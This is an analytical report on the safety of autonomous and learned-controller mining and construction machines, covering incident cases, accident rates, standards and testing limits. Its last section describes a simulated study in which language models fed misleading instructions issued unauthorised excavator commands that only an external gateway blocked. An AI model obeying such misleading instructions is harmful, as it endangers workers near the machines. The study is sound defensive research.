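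*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, identifies the mine as Goonyella. The state's chief inspector of coal mines told the magazine that the equipment had no defects. The inspectorate asked mines whether an alarm sounds before trucks restart after an outage, and whether the control room must first speak to the operators on the circuit. It also asked whether they had considered systems that detect when an excavator's operator is out of the seat.

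Automatic resumption is reasonable after the link drops for a few seconds, because nobody has had time to leave a cab, but it is dangerous after a longer outage. A certificate should therefore state how long a link-loss stop can last before it becomes a halted state.

The Fortescue collision of 11 February 2019 also involved a lost link, but its cause is less clear. A truck at the company's Christmas Creek mine reversed slowly into a parked one. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a press account in which the moving truck had first stopped when communications failed. When the wi-fi returned, its laser scanner detected the parked truck and it stayed still, but then it reversed anyway. CIO reported that Fortescue's chief executive denied the autonomous system had failed.

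There seems to be no public explanation of that last step. Somebody may have overridden the detection. Pascoe and colleagues found that trucks at Jimblebar detected an earth bank but reversed over it after an override. But there is no public evidence of an override at Christmas Creek.

### Trucks that cannot see a wet road

At about 11 pm on 16 March 2019, an empty autonomous truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine lost traction in heavy rain and slid into the path of a loaded one. The empty truck was moving at about 14 km/h and the loaded truck at 27 km/h. The regulator's director of mine safety told ATN that BHP had not applied its speed restrictions because the rain came so suddenly. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls while it investigated. Nobody is thought to have been working in the immediate area, according to *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks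 crash*.

The missing safeguard was a lower speed in wet areas, which staff had to set because Jimblebar's driverless trucks could not detect wet roads. A human driver notices the rain, slows down and warns the others. Pascoe and colleagues linked wet and slippery roads to 27% of the mine's driverless truck incidents.

Braking can make a slide worse. In February 2016, a driverless truck at a Western Australian mine drifted out of its lane on a recently watered road, braked heavily and slid about 20 metres. At Jimblebar, trucks that lost the network braked at once and often left their lanes. An all-stop or a link-loss stop on a wet ramp could therefore make a truck slide into oncoming traffic. Tests of the stop functions should include a wet road and measure how far the truck moves both sideways and forwards.

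### A dozer and an excavator in the same zone

On 27 May 2019, a semi-autonomous dozer reversed into an occupied excavator at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes the day in detail.

Three dozers were pushing rock along parallel lanes called slots, while a 120-tonne excavator cleared loose material from the rock face behind them. A trainee was controlling the dozers, supervised by an experienced operator. After lunch, the excavator operator discussed the afternoon's work with them, but nobody mentioned where each dozer was. The excavator operator believed that all three had moved south, but one was still in slot 16, at the northern end.

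An earth bank separated the excavator from the dozers, but the bank ended before slot 16. The excavator worked its way past the end of the bank, and a dozer reversed into it at about 7 km/h. The dozer pushed the excavator 1.5 metres sideways and kept trying to reach its programmed position. The dozer stopped about 14 seconds after first contact, only because the control system had detected five seconds of track slip. The excavator operator was not injured but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the ladder.

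Nearly every safeguard that could have acted earlier was missing or broken. The excavator lacked the dozers' tracking system, and its other tracking unit was out of order. The person at the control room screen was dealing with a fault on a different dozer. The excavator operator tried to radio for help but could not get through in time, and had no other way to stop the dozer, according to NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019). The zone's boundary did not prevent the collision because the excavator was supposed to be inside it.

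The mine had identified collision avoidance as a possible safeguard in its risk assessment but had decided that it was not reasonably practicable. About four months after the accident, the mine was using such a system. It warns the operators when a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator's centre and stops the dozer at 20 metres. At 7 km/h, a dozer covers the five metres between the warning and the stop in less than three seconds, so the automatic stop matters more than the warning.

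Since a collision involving semi-autonomous equipment at the Wilpinjong mine, everyone who enters the zone carries a device that stops all dozers within 400 metres. The excavator operator can also stop them from the cab, according to *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision* (Australia's Mining Monthly). The mine requires at least two slots between manned equipment and an active dozer slot.

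With these controls in place, the mine no longer needs earth banks inside the zone. The dozers' frequent movements had made the bank unreliable, but replacing the banks is questionable because a bank works without a satellite signal or radio, and the excavator's tracking unit was broken on the day of the accident. The mine has at least added the new systems to its pre-operation checks.

### The record outside Australia

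Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident data internationally but found detailed descriptions only in Australia. They also searched 91,957 American mining injuries and near misses from 2010 to 2020 and found 76 cases labelled as automation, none of which involved automated mining equipment.

A more recent dispute in Chile shows how little outsiders can learn without a regulator's report. In August 2025, a union at BHP's Escondida copper mine said that an autonomous truck had hit a shovel and that another had overturned the week before. BHP replied that one of the incidents had happened in March and that the shovel collision had endangered no one, according to Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*. The union pointed out that people still work in the area, for instance to maintain roads.

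The main published comparisons of accident rates come from BHP and Rio Tinto, so they leave out construction sites and China's fleets. In *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that the Chinese company CiDi alone has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China.

News reports can also omit whether a machine was autonomous. In July 2026, a large truck reversed over a light vehicle at Peak Downs, a Queensland coal mine, killing one worker and leaving another with life-threatening injuries. Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026) does not mention whether the truck had a driver, so we can't yet count the death as evidence for or against autonomy.

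### Are driverless trucks safer?

In the first eight months of 2023, Queensland coal mines reported 25 collisions or unplanned movements of heavy equipment in which an operator had briefly fallen asleep. Dump truck drivers made up 80% of the workers involved. A driverless truck removes the risk of a driver falling asleep, and it has no driver on board to be hurt if it overturns.

Pascoe and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, classifying 998 haul truck incidents at Jimblebar from the financial years 2014 to 2018, while the mine was switching to driverless trucks.

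| | Manned trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries | 136 to drivers | 3 to technicians |
| Failures to give way to another haul truck | 74 | 0 |
| Slides or lane breaches | 20 slides | 190 lane breaches |

Injuries fell sharply, largely because nobody was sitting in the cab. Incidents as a whole were only 11% less frequent with driverless trucks.

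A much more impressive figure, a 91% fall in the site's incident rate over the period, is more widely cited but deserves little weight until somebody explains a discrepancy in the original article. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite the fall, as does *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), which calls the collision risk of autonomous trucks markedly lower. The original article gives an overall average of 921 incidents per million hours, but its highest rate for any single year is 858. An average can't be higher than every value that goes into it, so the annual rates must rest on different hours or different counts.

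Reporting bias at Jimblebar could favor either driverless or human-driven trucks. Mine staff had filed many driverless incidents under financial rather than safety impacts, so the researchers missed them when they first searched only for health and safety impacts. Counting only safety impacts would make driverless trucks look better than they were. But driverless trucks could also look worse by comparison, because their software can record every lane breach, while a driver who drifts out of lane may not tell anyone.

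The difference was bigger at Rio Tinto, which counted about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck-hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manned ones. Most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that they may differ from the manned ones in more than autonomy. Jimblebar's driverless incident rate is about 3,000 times Rio Tinto's near-miss rate, although both are per million truck-hours. The two companies were clearly counting very different things, so their rates can't be compared.

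BHP's head of iron ore in Western Australia told investors that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than the company's non-autonomous mines, according to AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*. That compares one mine with others that may have different roads and traffic. Fortescue's chief executive, quoted in *Not so autonomous*, cited 24.7 million kilometres of safe travel, a figure that measures distance travelled and doesn't include a count of incidents.

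Truck-hours are also an imperfect measure of exposure because they count how long trucks run, not how often people come near them. If automation halves the number of people in the pit, injuries per truck-hour should fall even if the trucks are no better at avoiding anyone. Miners would benefit, but the improvement would not carry over to a site where people walk among the machines. To assess machines for such a site, a certifier needs the number of incidents per encounter between a person and a machine, which none of these sources gives.

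Deaths are too rare to show the effect of automation, though they would be the least ambiguous measure. Western Australia had five fatal haul truck incidents between 2000 and 2012, according to a government count that Pascoe and colleagues cite. Automation has very likely reduced injuries among truck drivers. It has probably reduced collisions too, but the claim of a tenfold reduction is based on one company's figures.

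### What the cases can show about ISO 17757

These cases can't show how well ISO 17757 works, because the regulators' accounts do not record whether any of the machines conformed to it. The water cart collision happened three years before ISO published the first edition of the standard. The collisions at Jimblebar, Christmas Creek and Wilpinjong in 2019 happened just before the current edition came out. The boarding near miss and the Goonyella collision happened after that, but the trucks may have been older than the current edition.

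Accidents and near misses can show whether the rules for autonomous machines address what went wrong. The trucks in the boarding near miss had the mode indicator that ISO 17757 requires, but nobody looked at it. Change management was the weak point in the water cart collision, and the fuller guidance on it is not binding.

Wilpinjong shows a more serious weakness in the standard, which leaves the decision about a remote stop to the risk assessment. The mine's assessment identified a useful safeguard, but the mine rejected it as impracticable until a dozer hit an excavator. A certification scheme should require a portable stop wherever people work in the same zone as the machines, and an outside assessor should review any decision to reject a safeguard.

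Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider the existing standards and guidelines incomplete because they pay too little attention to how people and automated equipment work together.

### Where the errors arise

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 incidents with automated equipment in Western Australia's public database for January 2010 to May 2021. Of these, 53 involved trucks and eight involved drill rigs. In the largest group, 18 truck incidents, a manned vehicle entered the path reserved for a truck. Seven of those ended in a collision. Loss of traction accounted for ten incidents, and failed mechanical or electrical parts for another ten.

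Several other cases also began with a mismatch between the control system and the site. In May 2018, an error in its updated boundary led an autonomous drill to cross a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers called the control room, and the drill stopped about 15 metres from a manned drill. In October 2018, a worker started a stranded truck on a ramp to drive it away manually. Every component worked as intended, but the truck had not yet begun broadcasting its position, so a passing driverless truck had no warning and could not stop in time.

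WorkSafe WA's *Health and safety bulletin No. 9* lists a similar weakness, poor compliance with the procedures for entering and parking in autonomous areas.

In one exception, an autonomous drill hit a parked light vehicle in October 2018, and the public summary gives no reason. Stop commands can also fail. In Queensland's underground coal mines, remote-controlled machines kept running briefly after a stop command because dirt had jammed the handset controls, according to RSHQ's *Uncontrolled movement of remote-controlled mining equipment* (2023). Those machines were not autonomous, but a portable stop device could jam in the same way.

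On the whole, the evidence suggests that errors involving people, maps and procedures cause more trouble than runaway machines, though this pattern depends partly on how investigators describe causes. The 2019 collision at Jimblebar happened both because staff had not lowered the speed limit and because the trucks could not detect that the road was wet. A mining company has reason to stress the first cause. After a truck slid off its path on an overwatered ramp in July 2017, engineers concluded that it had operated as designed. If so, the design was not good enough for a wet ramp.

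Haight and Burgess-Limerick therefore recommend adding methods that do not start from broken parts. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers take each command in the system and ask when giving or withholding it would be dangerous. For example, it would be dangerous to give the command that lets a stopped truck resume while somebody is climbing aboard or while the excavator operator is out of the cab.

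## Which assumptions about testing fail when the controller is learned?

After most of the mine accidents, engineers could say which rule the machine had followed, because somebody had written it. A learned controller's behavior comes instead from training, which adjusts thousands of numbers in a neural network until the machine's movements score well. Engineers judge the result mainly by trying it out, so testing has to provide much of the assurance that they get from reading the design of conventional software.

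### What learned controllers do on heavy machines now

Learned controllers have recently moved from research projects to paid work. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported in November that Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company, had fitted its system to excavators of 20 to 80 tons. On one project, the excavators had loaded 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) of earth into trucks under human supervision. Obando reported in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (2026) that by August 2026 the excavators were working with empty cabs on several American sites.

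*Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) describes excavators that clear ground and make rough cuts in Texas and Nevada without an operator. A site manager sets the plan and leaves the rest to an *end-to-end* model, in which learning covers the whole path from sensor data to motion. Bedrock trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of field work. The company's chief executive told The Robot Report that it produces a trajectory for the machine and learns by emulating the best operators. People and water trucks come close to these excavators, so the controller has to work even when the zone around the machine isn't empty.

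Investors valued Bedrock at $4.1 billion in October, according to Dina (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers*. No failure rate for its machines seems to be public. Other manufacturers are at an earlier stage. An autonomous Develon excavator first worked on a live construction site in June 2026, according to MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction*.

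Earlier systems relied less on learning. *HEAP* (Jud, Kerscher and colleagues, 2021) described a 12-ton walking excavator that drove, balanced and moved its arm with controllers designed by engineers. Baidu's excavator combined learned perception and planning with conventional optimisation. *AES* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2020) reported that it ran for 24 hours at a waste plant without human help.

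University teams publish technical details that companies usually keep private. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained to pick up boulders with an ordinary digging bucket, using the same model of excavator as HEAP. The controller receives joint positions, speeds and torques, bucket movement, its own previous commands and 20 laser-scanner points on the target rock. It outputs a speed for each of five joints, and conventional controllers convert those speeds into valve currents.

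The team used *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. They trained the controller in simulation for the equivalent of about eight years, on scans of 50 real rocks and on soil that ranged from soft to hard. It succeeded 94% of the time in simulation but 70% of the time in 40 trials on the real excavator, compared with 83% for a human operator.

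*Imitation learning* instead fits a network to examples of what a skilled operator or program did. *IL-ACT* (Shahna, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it to move the bucket tip of a 30-ton excavator to set points and along set curves. The network takes in 14 numbers describing the joints' angles and speeds, the direction and distance to the goal, and a time horizon. It outputs four joint speeds. The team trained it on recordings of operators and on the output of a conventional program that calculates movements. During operation, an adaptive controller corrects the network's commands, and a *governor* limits the commanded speed and acceleration.

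This combination reached all 100 test goals with an average error of less than 5 millimetres. A conventional controller missed five goals, or 14 when the team added hydraulic disturbances. But these results all come from simulation, and the governor limited the machine's swing to 0.6 degrees a second. At that speed, a quarter turn would take at least two and a half minutes.

*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (Roullier, Chevet and colleagues, 2026) tested reinforcement learning on a real 23.2-ton loader. One network controls speed by setting the gear direction, engine speed and brake. Its inputs are the speed error, the steering angle, how fast that angle is changing and the size of the network's last command change. The team trained it on a second network that predicts how the loader responds, then ran it on the real loader without further training.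 It followed a changing speed command with a 1.3-second delay, compared with 3.8 seconds for a conventional controller. A third network chooses the speed and steering, and a safety filter corrects its choices near obstacles.

### Can engineers list the failures in advance?

The methods in ISO 17757 contain several unstated assumptions about controllers. One is that people can foresee how a machine might go wrong, since a risk assessment starts with a list of hazards.

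Engineers can still list the dangerous movements of an excavator with a learned controller, such as swinging into a worker, dropping its load or cutting a cable, but they can't list every situation in which the network will command them. On HEAP, a table of 13 pairs of values linked a piston's desired speed to the current in its valve, and an engineer could check every pair. The network in IL-ACT has 103,044 adjustable numbers, and an engineer could not tell from reading them when it might fail.

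During training, Grütter and colleagues deducted reward when the bucket moved faster than 0.6 metres per second and ended the attempt at 1.2 metres per second. These rules make fast movements less likely, but they do not limit the machine's speed after training. The simulation they describe contained an excavator, rocks and soil but no people, so the controller could not have learned to avoid anyone. Its inputs also describe only the chosen rock, so they would not show a person standing next to it. Some other system would have to detect that person and stop the arm.

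Limiting a network's outputs makes its failures easier to foresee. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), the network for a Hitachi excavator outputs only four numbers, which a conventional program turns into a predefined type of bucket path. Engineers can examine the range of possible paths beforehand and exclude those that would overload the arm or hit the machine's own tracks. They can't do this as thoroughly for a network that commands every joint several times a second.

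### How perception fails with nothing broken

Performance levels assume that dangerous acts result from faults, but on one test path the loader strayed 1.54 metres off course although no component had failed. It had to change from reverse to forward on sloping ground, and it overshot the turning point because its speed controller ran slightly faster than commanded. Conventional trucks have also slid off wet ramps without a component failing, so the problem predates learning, but learning adds many new ways for a working machine to do the wrong thing.

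Clause 7 of ISO 17757 lists four perception failures, and a neural network can produce all four even when its hardware is working properly.

A detector can miss an object or report it late. Detection networks usually give each possible object a score and report only those that score above a threshold. A worker in a muddy raincoat, half hidden in a trench, might score 0.4 when the threshold is 0.5, so the network would not report the worker. In the boulder trials, the vision system lost track of small rocks when they disappeared behind the bucket, while the human operator remembered where they were.

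Filters that engineers add to steady a detector can cause delays. *From Target Selection to Digging* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a digging system for a scaled-down excavator that accepts a new digging target only after it has appeared in three successive maps. The recordings contain nearly seven maps a second, so this takes up to about half a second. That delay is harmless when choosing where to dig, but the same filter on a person detector would take half a second from the time available to stop. The system's digging network also carries out ten commands before it receives a new image.

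Catching more real objects also means more false detections. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would catch the worker in the trench, but the machine might also mistake clouds of dust for obstacles and stop. If a site loses an hour a day to such stops, its operators have a reason to raise the threshold again. Older methods also produce false detections. Grütter and colleagues mention a purely geometric method that can split a single rock into several on uneven ground.

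A system can also misjudge the position of a real object. When a boulder was partly buried, the laser scanner measured only the visible part, so the 20 points represented a rock smaller than the actual one. If a heap of soil hides half of a person, a network could get that person's position wrong for the same reason.

A learned controller is likely to misclassify things that fall outside its training data. A network that sorts objects into a fixed set of classes has to put everything into one of them. If no training image showed a pipe layer lying down to reach into a trench, the network might classify a person in that position as a pipe. Self-diagnosis would not detect the error, because the camera, cables and computer all work. An empty fault log after an accident therefore does not rule out an error by the learned controller.

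### Does the same test give the same result?

A *frozen* network, one whose numbers no longer change, usually gives the same output for the same input, like any other program. But on a worksite the input is never exactly the same twice. Roullier and colleagues' loader has no sensors for the engaged gear, hydraulic pressure or soil condition, so it can respond differently to the same command even when all its readings match. The speed network also keeps an internal memory, so its command depends on what happened earlier. Computing time also varies. The safety filter usually issued a new command every 0.28 seconds but once took 0.59 seconds.

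Wear and soil affect conventional machines too, but with a neural network, a slight change in the input can produce a different movement, and engineers can't easily predict which changes will do this. One successful test is therefore weak evidence, so the tester has to repeat it and report a success rate with its uncertainty.

In the boulder trials, the controller succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 55% and 82%. The human operator's 33 successes are similarly uncertain, so the trials don't establish that the human was better. The trials also included only one operator, who had about 300 hours of experience, and Oitzman reports that mastering an excavator typically takes five years or more.

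Training a learned controller is often less repeatable than running it. Shahna and colleagues trained their network from three random starting points and got three different controllers from closely matched training. A certificate therefore has to identify the exact network file, not just the training method and data.

### Is the tested version the one that runs?

Bedrock Robotics' *Advanced Autonomy for the Built World* advertises "operational capabilities that improve continuously". If these improvements reach working machines as software updates, an excavator that passed its tests in March may have a different controller in June.

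Some systems also change while they work. In IL-ACT, the network stays frozen, but the adaptive controller keeps estimating how strongly each joint responds to commands. It adjusted these estimates 11,192 times during one simulated run of just under four hours. The software keeps every estimate between 0.35 and 1.8, where 1 means that the joint responds as expected. Testers can therefore try the machine with the estimates held at these limits, which they can't do with a network that keeps training.

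Banning all adaptation would make some machines less accurate. Letting the estimates change reduced the average tracking error by 22% when the sensors were noisy. A sensible rule would permit adaptation within tested limits and treat any change to the network itself as a new version.

The certificate should also cover the settings around the network. Raising a detection threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 changes only one line in a configuration file, but it would remove the worker in the trench from the list of obstacles. A new network can also surprise people, as the unannounced junction at Jimblebar did. Site staff should know how the machine's behaviour has changed before an update goes live, and they need a way to return to the old version.

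### Can anyone describe the operating domain?

An operational design domain lists conditions that people can observe and write down, such as slope, visibility and type of material, but a network may fail because of conditions that the list leaves out. For example, a domain of "rocks between 40 and 70 centimetres" includes rocks that are partly buried or hidden from the camera by the excavator's own arm.

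The wording of a domain can also hide a steep drop in performance. For comparison, Grütter and colleagues tested an earlier learned controller, trained to dig soil, on the boulder task in simulation. It picked up 86% of small rocks in soft soil but only 4% in hard soil, and it never picked up a large rock in hard soil. A domain that specified rock size but not soil hardness would include both the conditions that produced the 86% and those that produced the 4%.

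Adding more conditions to the description quickly makes testing unmanageable. The boulder trials covered two sizes of rock and two kinds of soil, with ten attempts at each of the four combinations. A site with ten relevant conditions, each with three possible values, would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Ten attempts at each would require 590,490 trials.

Engineers have to select the combinations that matter most and may overlook a dangerous one. A narrower domain reduces that risk. The scaled-down excavator of Zhao, Pan and colleagues dug only one type of soil while standing still, so its tests support operation only under those conditions. A manufacturer can start with a domain that small and extend it as evidence comes in. The machine or its supervisor then has to notice when conditions fall outside the domain, which is another perception task and can fail in the same ways.

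### How much failure-free running is enough?

Manufacturers might hope to avoid these difficulties by running the machines for long enough without an accident. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, this probability must be no more than 5%, which gives

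T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

Showing that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours takes about 3 million hours of operation without one. A fleet of 100 machines that each run 6,000 hours a year would need five years. If one dangerous failure occurred in that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours, or nearly eight years.

| Hours without a dangerous failure | What they show with 95% confidence | Time needed by 100 machines |
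|---|---|---|
| 24 | Fewer than one per 8 hours | Less than an hour |
| 50,000 | Fewer than one per 17,000 hours | One month |
| 3 million | Fewer than one per million hours | Five years |
| 30 million | Fewer than one per 10 million hours | 50 years |

The 24-hour run of Baidu's excavator was an achievement for 2020, but as safety evidence it belongs in the first row. Bedrock's tens of thousands of hours can't simply go in the second row, because the company trained its model on them. They don't measure how the finished model performs, and Oitzman does not say that they were free of dangerous failures.

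Engineers can calculate a conventional stop circuit's performance level from the known failure rates of its relays, valves and sensors, which manufacturers have used in many other machines. The complete circuit therefore doesn't need millions of hours of testing. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates of this kind.

Even 3 million hours may be weaker evidence than the formula implies. If all 100 machines run the same network, they share its weaknesses, and running them on 100 similar sites tests that network in less varied conditions than the total implies. Hours on dry clay are little evidence of how the machine will perform in snow, and its ability to avoid people isn't tested at all when nobody is nearby.

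The network itself may not have to meet the one-in-a-million target, because a stop chain that works without it can prevent some of its errors from causing harm.

### What evidence survives an update?

An update that changes behaviour can invalidate evidence from earlier operation. If a company updates its 100 machines every month, each version accumulates only 50,000 hours. Even a month without failures would provide only one-sixtieth of the evidence the target requires. A company that updates this often therefore has to reuse some evidence from earlier versions.

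Evidence about unchanged parts is the easiest to keep. Braking tests remain valid if the brakes, the machine's weight and its maximum speed stay the same. Dividing the work among separate networks also helps. In the system of Zhao, Pan and colleagues, one network moves the bucket to the pile and carries the load away, another digs, and a fixed routine empties the bucket. The team could retrain the digging network without changing the others, but they would still have to check the handover, because the new network might leave the bucket fuller or at a different angle. An end-to-end model like Bedrock's has no such boundary, so retraining can alter perception and motion together.

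Engineers can test much less if they can prove that an update affects only certain situations. Suppose it changes behaviour only in heavy rain, which makes up 1% of operating time. To keep the added risk below one dangerous failure per million operating hours, they need to show that dangerous failures in heavy rain are rarer than one per 10,000 hours of such rain. That takes about 30,000 hours of heavy rain instead of 3 million hours of all weather. The fleet would still need five years to encounter that much rain in normal operation, so the engineers would have to create it on a test site or in simulation.

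Simulated hours count only where the simulation has already predicted results in the field. The boulder simulation did not predict them well enough. The average success rate was 94% in simulation but 70% on the real machine, and the worst case differed too. Success was lowest for large rocks in hard soil in simulation, at 88%, and for small rocks in hard soil in the field, at 50%. Each field figure rests on only ten attempts, but the team also found a cause for the gap. In simulation, the software always assigned the right laser points to the rock, whereas on the real excavator a vision network had to find them and often failed when the bucket blocked the view.

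Simulation worked better for the loader's speed control. When the same conventional controller drove the simulated and real loaders, their speeds typically differed by about 0.19 metres per second. The team had recorded the real loader on many types of ground over a long period. *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (2025) describes successful transfer from simulation to conventional construction machinery as rare.

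An imperfect simulation is more useful for rejecting an update to the controller than for approving one. If the new version hits a simulated worker that the old version avoided, the company has good reason to stop the release. But a new version that avoids everyone in simulation still needs field tests of whatever the simulation leaves out.

### Draft standards for learned controllers

ISO's draft on the safety of the intended functionality, ISO/CD 6135, covers hazards that arise without a fault. In June 2026 it was at stage 30.20, meaning ISO had sent the committee draft out for consultation. It still needs further drafts and votes before publication.

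The draft covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, but not deliberate abuse or cyberattacks. Leaving automatic digging switched on while walking round the machine would probably count as foreseeable misuse. The draft would make manufacturers look for situations like the worker in the trench before a machine goes on sale, but compliance can't show that they have found them all. It also doesn't provide for machines that keep learning in operation. IL-ACT is a borderline case because its network stays frozen while its estimates change. ISO should specify whether adaptation within fixed limits counts as learning.

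The draft would also apply when a manufacturer adapts an existing system to a new operating domain or new behaviour, which is useful for model updates. Bedrock wants to move from rough cuts to finer work, and that change would require a new assessment under the standard. But the draft excludes machines built before its publication. Bedrock's system is designed for installation on existing excavators, so it is unclear whether a new controller on an old machine would be covered. The final text should settle this with a rule based on the controller's age as well as the machine's.

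ISO/WD 25366, the companion draft on human-factors verification, applies to "indeterminate" control systems, whose outputs are uncertain, after manufacturers have developed and evaluated them using ISO 6135. By June 2026 it was still a working draft, with its comment period closed (stage 20.60), and was further from publication than ISO 6135.

The abstract does not specify the tests. One plausible approach is to give the controller the same practical examination as an operator, much as Grütter and colleagues did with their boulders. Examiners would not need to understand the network's internal workings, just as they don't need to understand an operator's brain. The examination would measure how well the controller performs typical tasks and how it compares with people.

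An operator's examination can be short because examiners already know a lot about people. Someone who avoids a standing colleague will almost certainly avoid one who is lying down. A neural network may not, so it needs a much broader examination. Even then, a few hundred tasks can't reveal a failure that occurs once in a million hours.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, gives guidance on AI and functional safety in all industries but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technologies by whether engineers can apply existing functional-safety standards to them fully, only with additional methods, or not at all. It also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that a conventional safety function constrains. These distinctions can help an engineer decide where in a machine to use a network, but they don't show that any particular network is safe. Its successor,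 ISO/IEC TS 22440, sets requirements, which can oblige a manufacturer to produce evidence but don't remove the limits of testing.

### What a proven bound proves

Another solution is to surround the network with conventional software whose limits engineers can prove. Shahna (2025), in *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization*, argues that heavy machines need this kind of control theory to meet standards such as TR 5469. The thesis combines a neural network with an adaptive controller and puts both under two safety layers with different authority.

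The governor in IL-ACT is a simple example. It limits the speed and acceleration of the commands and keeps the commanded joint positions within a set range, whatever the network requests. These limits are proven to hold as long as the governor can find a command that satisfies all of them at once. If it can't, it reports a fault and slows the joints down. The proof covers only the commanded positions, and a real arm can lag behind or overshoot them. The simulated excavator could also swing through a full circle, so the limits would not protect a person standing within its reach.

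About every quarter of a second, Roullier and colleagues' filter predicts the path of both halves of the loader over the next few seconds. It accepts a plan only if the loader stays clear of every obstacle and can still stop safely at the end. If it can't find a new plan, it follows the previous one and stops, so a loader that starts with a safe plan always has one. At a steady 2 metres per second, the filter reserves about 3.3 metres for stopping, with further allowances for steering and for errors in the prediction.

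On the real machine, the filter kept the side of the loader about half a metre from the walls of a narrow corridor. The reference path would have taken it closer. This result is stronger evidence than IL-ACT's simulations, although it comes from a single work cycle.

The proof holds only if prediction errors stay within an allowance, which the team set at the largest error in their recordings. If they had recorded 99 comparable runs, there would be a 1% chance that the next run would produce a larger error. That would not necessarily cause a collision, but the guarantee would no longer apply. The filter's model also assumes flat ground, and the loader overshot on a slope in a test without the filter. The filter relies on the perception system to locate obstacles, so it can't protect a worker whom that system fails to detect.

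Within these limits, the filter's proof holds whatever speed and steering the planning network proposes, so the team could retrain that network without redoing the proof. Retraining the speed network would change how the loader responds to commands, so the team would have to measure the prediction errors again.

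## Can a learned or language-directed machine be stopped safely and reliably?

The loader's safety filter always keeps a stopping manoeuvre available, so the machine can stop whatever the planning network outputs. This protects people only if the machine stops somewhere safe, and ensuring that is a problem for all heavy machines. With learned controllers, training can also favour behaviour that makes stops rarer or less effective.

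### When standing still is dangerous

The end point described in ISO 17757 is a halted state, though the machine may have stopped somewhere dangerous. ISO 7334 instead describes a minimum risk condition, in which the machine may still be moving. ISO notes that this condition typically concerns the safety of operators, co-workers and bystanders, so spilling a load on empty ground would not normally prevent a machine from reaching it.

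A machine can be in one of these conditions without the other:

| Situation | Halted state | Minimum risk condition |
|---|---|---|
| Truck just past a bend on an active haul road, waiting for an operator to restart it | Yes | No |
| Truck with a faulty sensor, driving slowly to a service bay | No | Probably |
| Excavator with a full bucket above an occupied cab, waiting for an operator to restart it | Yes | No |
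| Excavator with its bucket on the ground, waiting for an operator to restart it | Yes | Yes |

Some robots need power to stay upright. ISO's *Robotics*, a committee draft numbered ISO/CD 25785-1, covers industrial robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". A category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, would make such a robot fall over. By a rough calculation, a robot that has its centre of mass one metre above the floor and already leans by 5 degrees would hit the floor little more than a second after losing power, leaving anyone beside it almost no time to move.

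The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover underground use or robots that a person steers remotely. In June 2026 it was still out for consultation within the committee, so its requirements may change.

Most earthmoving machines rest on tracks or wheels and won't fall over when the engine stops. But a wheel loader carrying a full bucket high can tip forward if it brakes hard, and an excavator mid-swing is moving several tonnes of arm, bucket and soil.

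### Withdrawing permission from a moving excavator

*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies how to interrupt a 30-ton excavator that takes its plans from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers tested their method in simulation.

An operator first defines a mission that lists the permitted dumping areas, movements and limits. The language model proposes a movement, a destination, a target and a speed, and a conventional program turns the proposal into a path for the excavator's four joints. A check of the mechanics alone would approve a path that is smooth and well within the machine's strength, even if it ends in an area that the operator had approved but has since closed.

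The team therefore put a *gateway* between the planner and the hydraulics. The gateway issues a single-use permit for one exact motion under the current mission, starting from a particular arm position. It checks everything again just before the motion begins. It tolerates about 6 degrees of joint drift, because a loaded arm never stays perfectly still. All 52 delayed starts in the loaded tests showed some drift, so a gateway that required an exact match would have rejected every one.

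The second check made a difference when the operator closed the dumping area half a second after approval, before the excavator had started to swing. A simpler gateway, which after approval checked only whether the permit was genuine, unexpired and unused, let the excavator dump the full load in the closed area. The complete system held the load until the area reopened.

The gateway also received 552 requests that were tampered with, outdated or otherwise hostile. None of them started unauthorised motion, and the gateway accepted all 120 legitimate requests. In a separate test, the team gave two small language models misleading instructions. With no gateway, 29 or 30 of every 30 resulting commands were unauthorised and went through, even when the models had standing instructions to work safely. Checks outside the models blocked all of them.

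### Three ways to stop a full bucket

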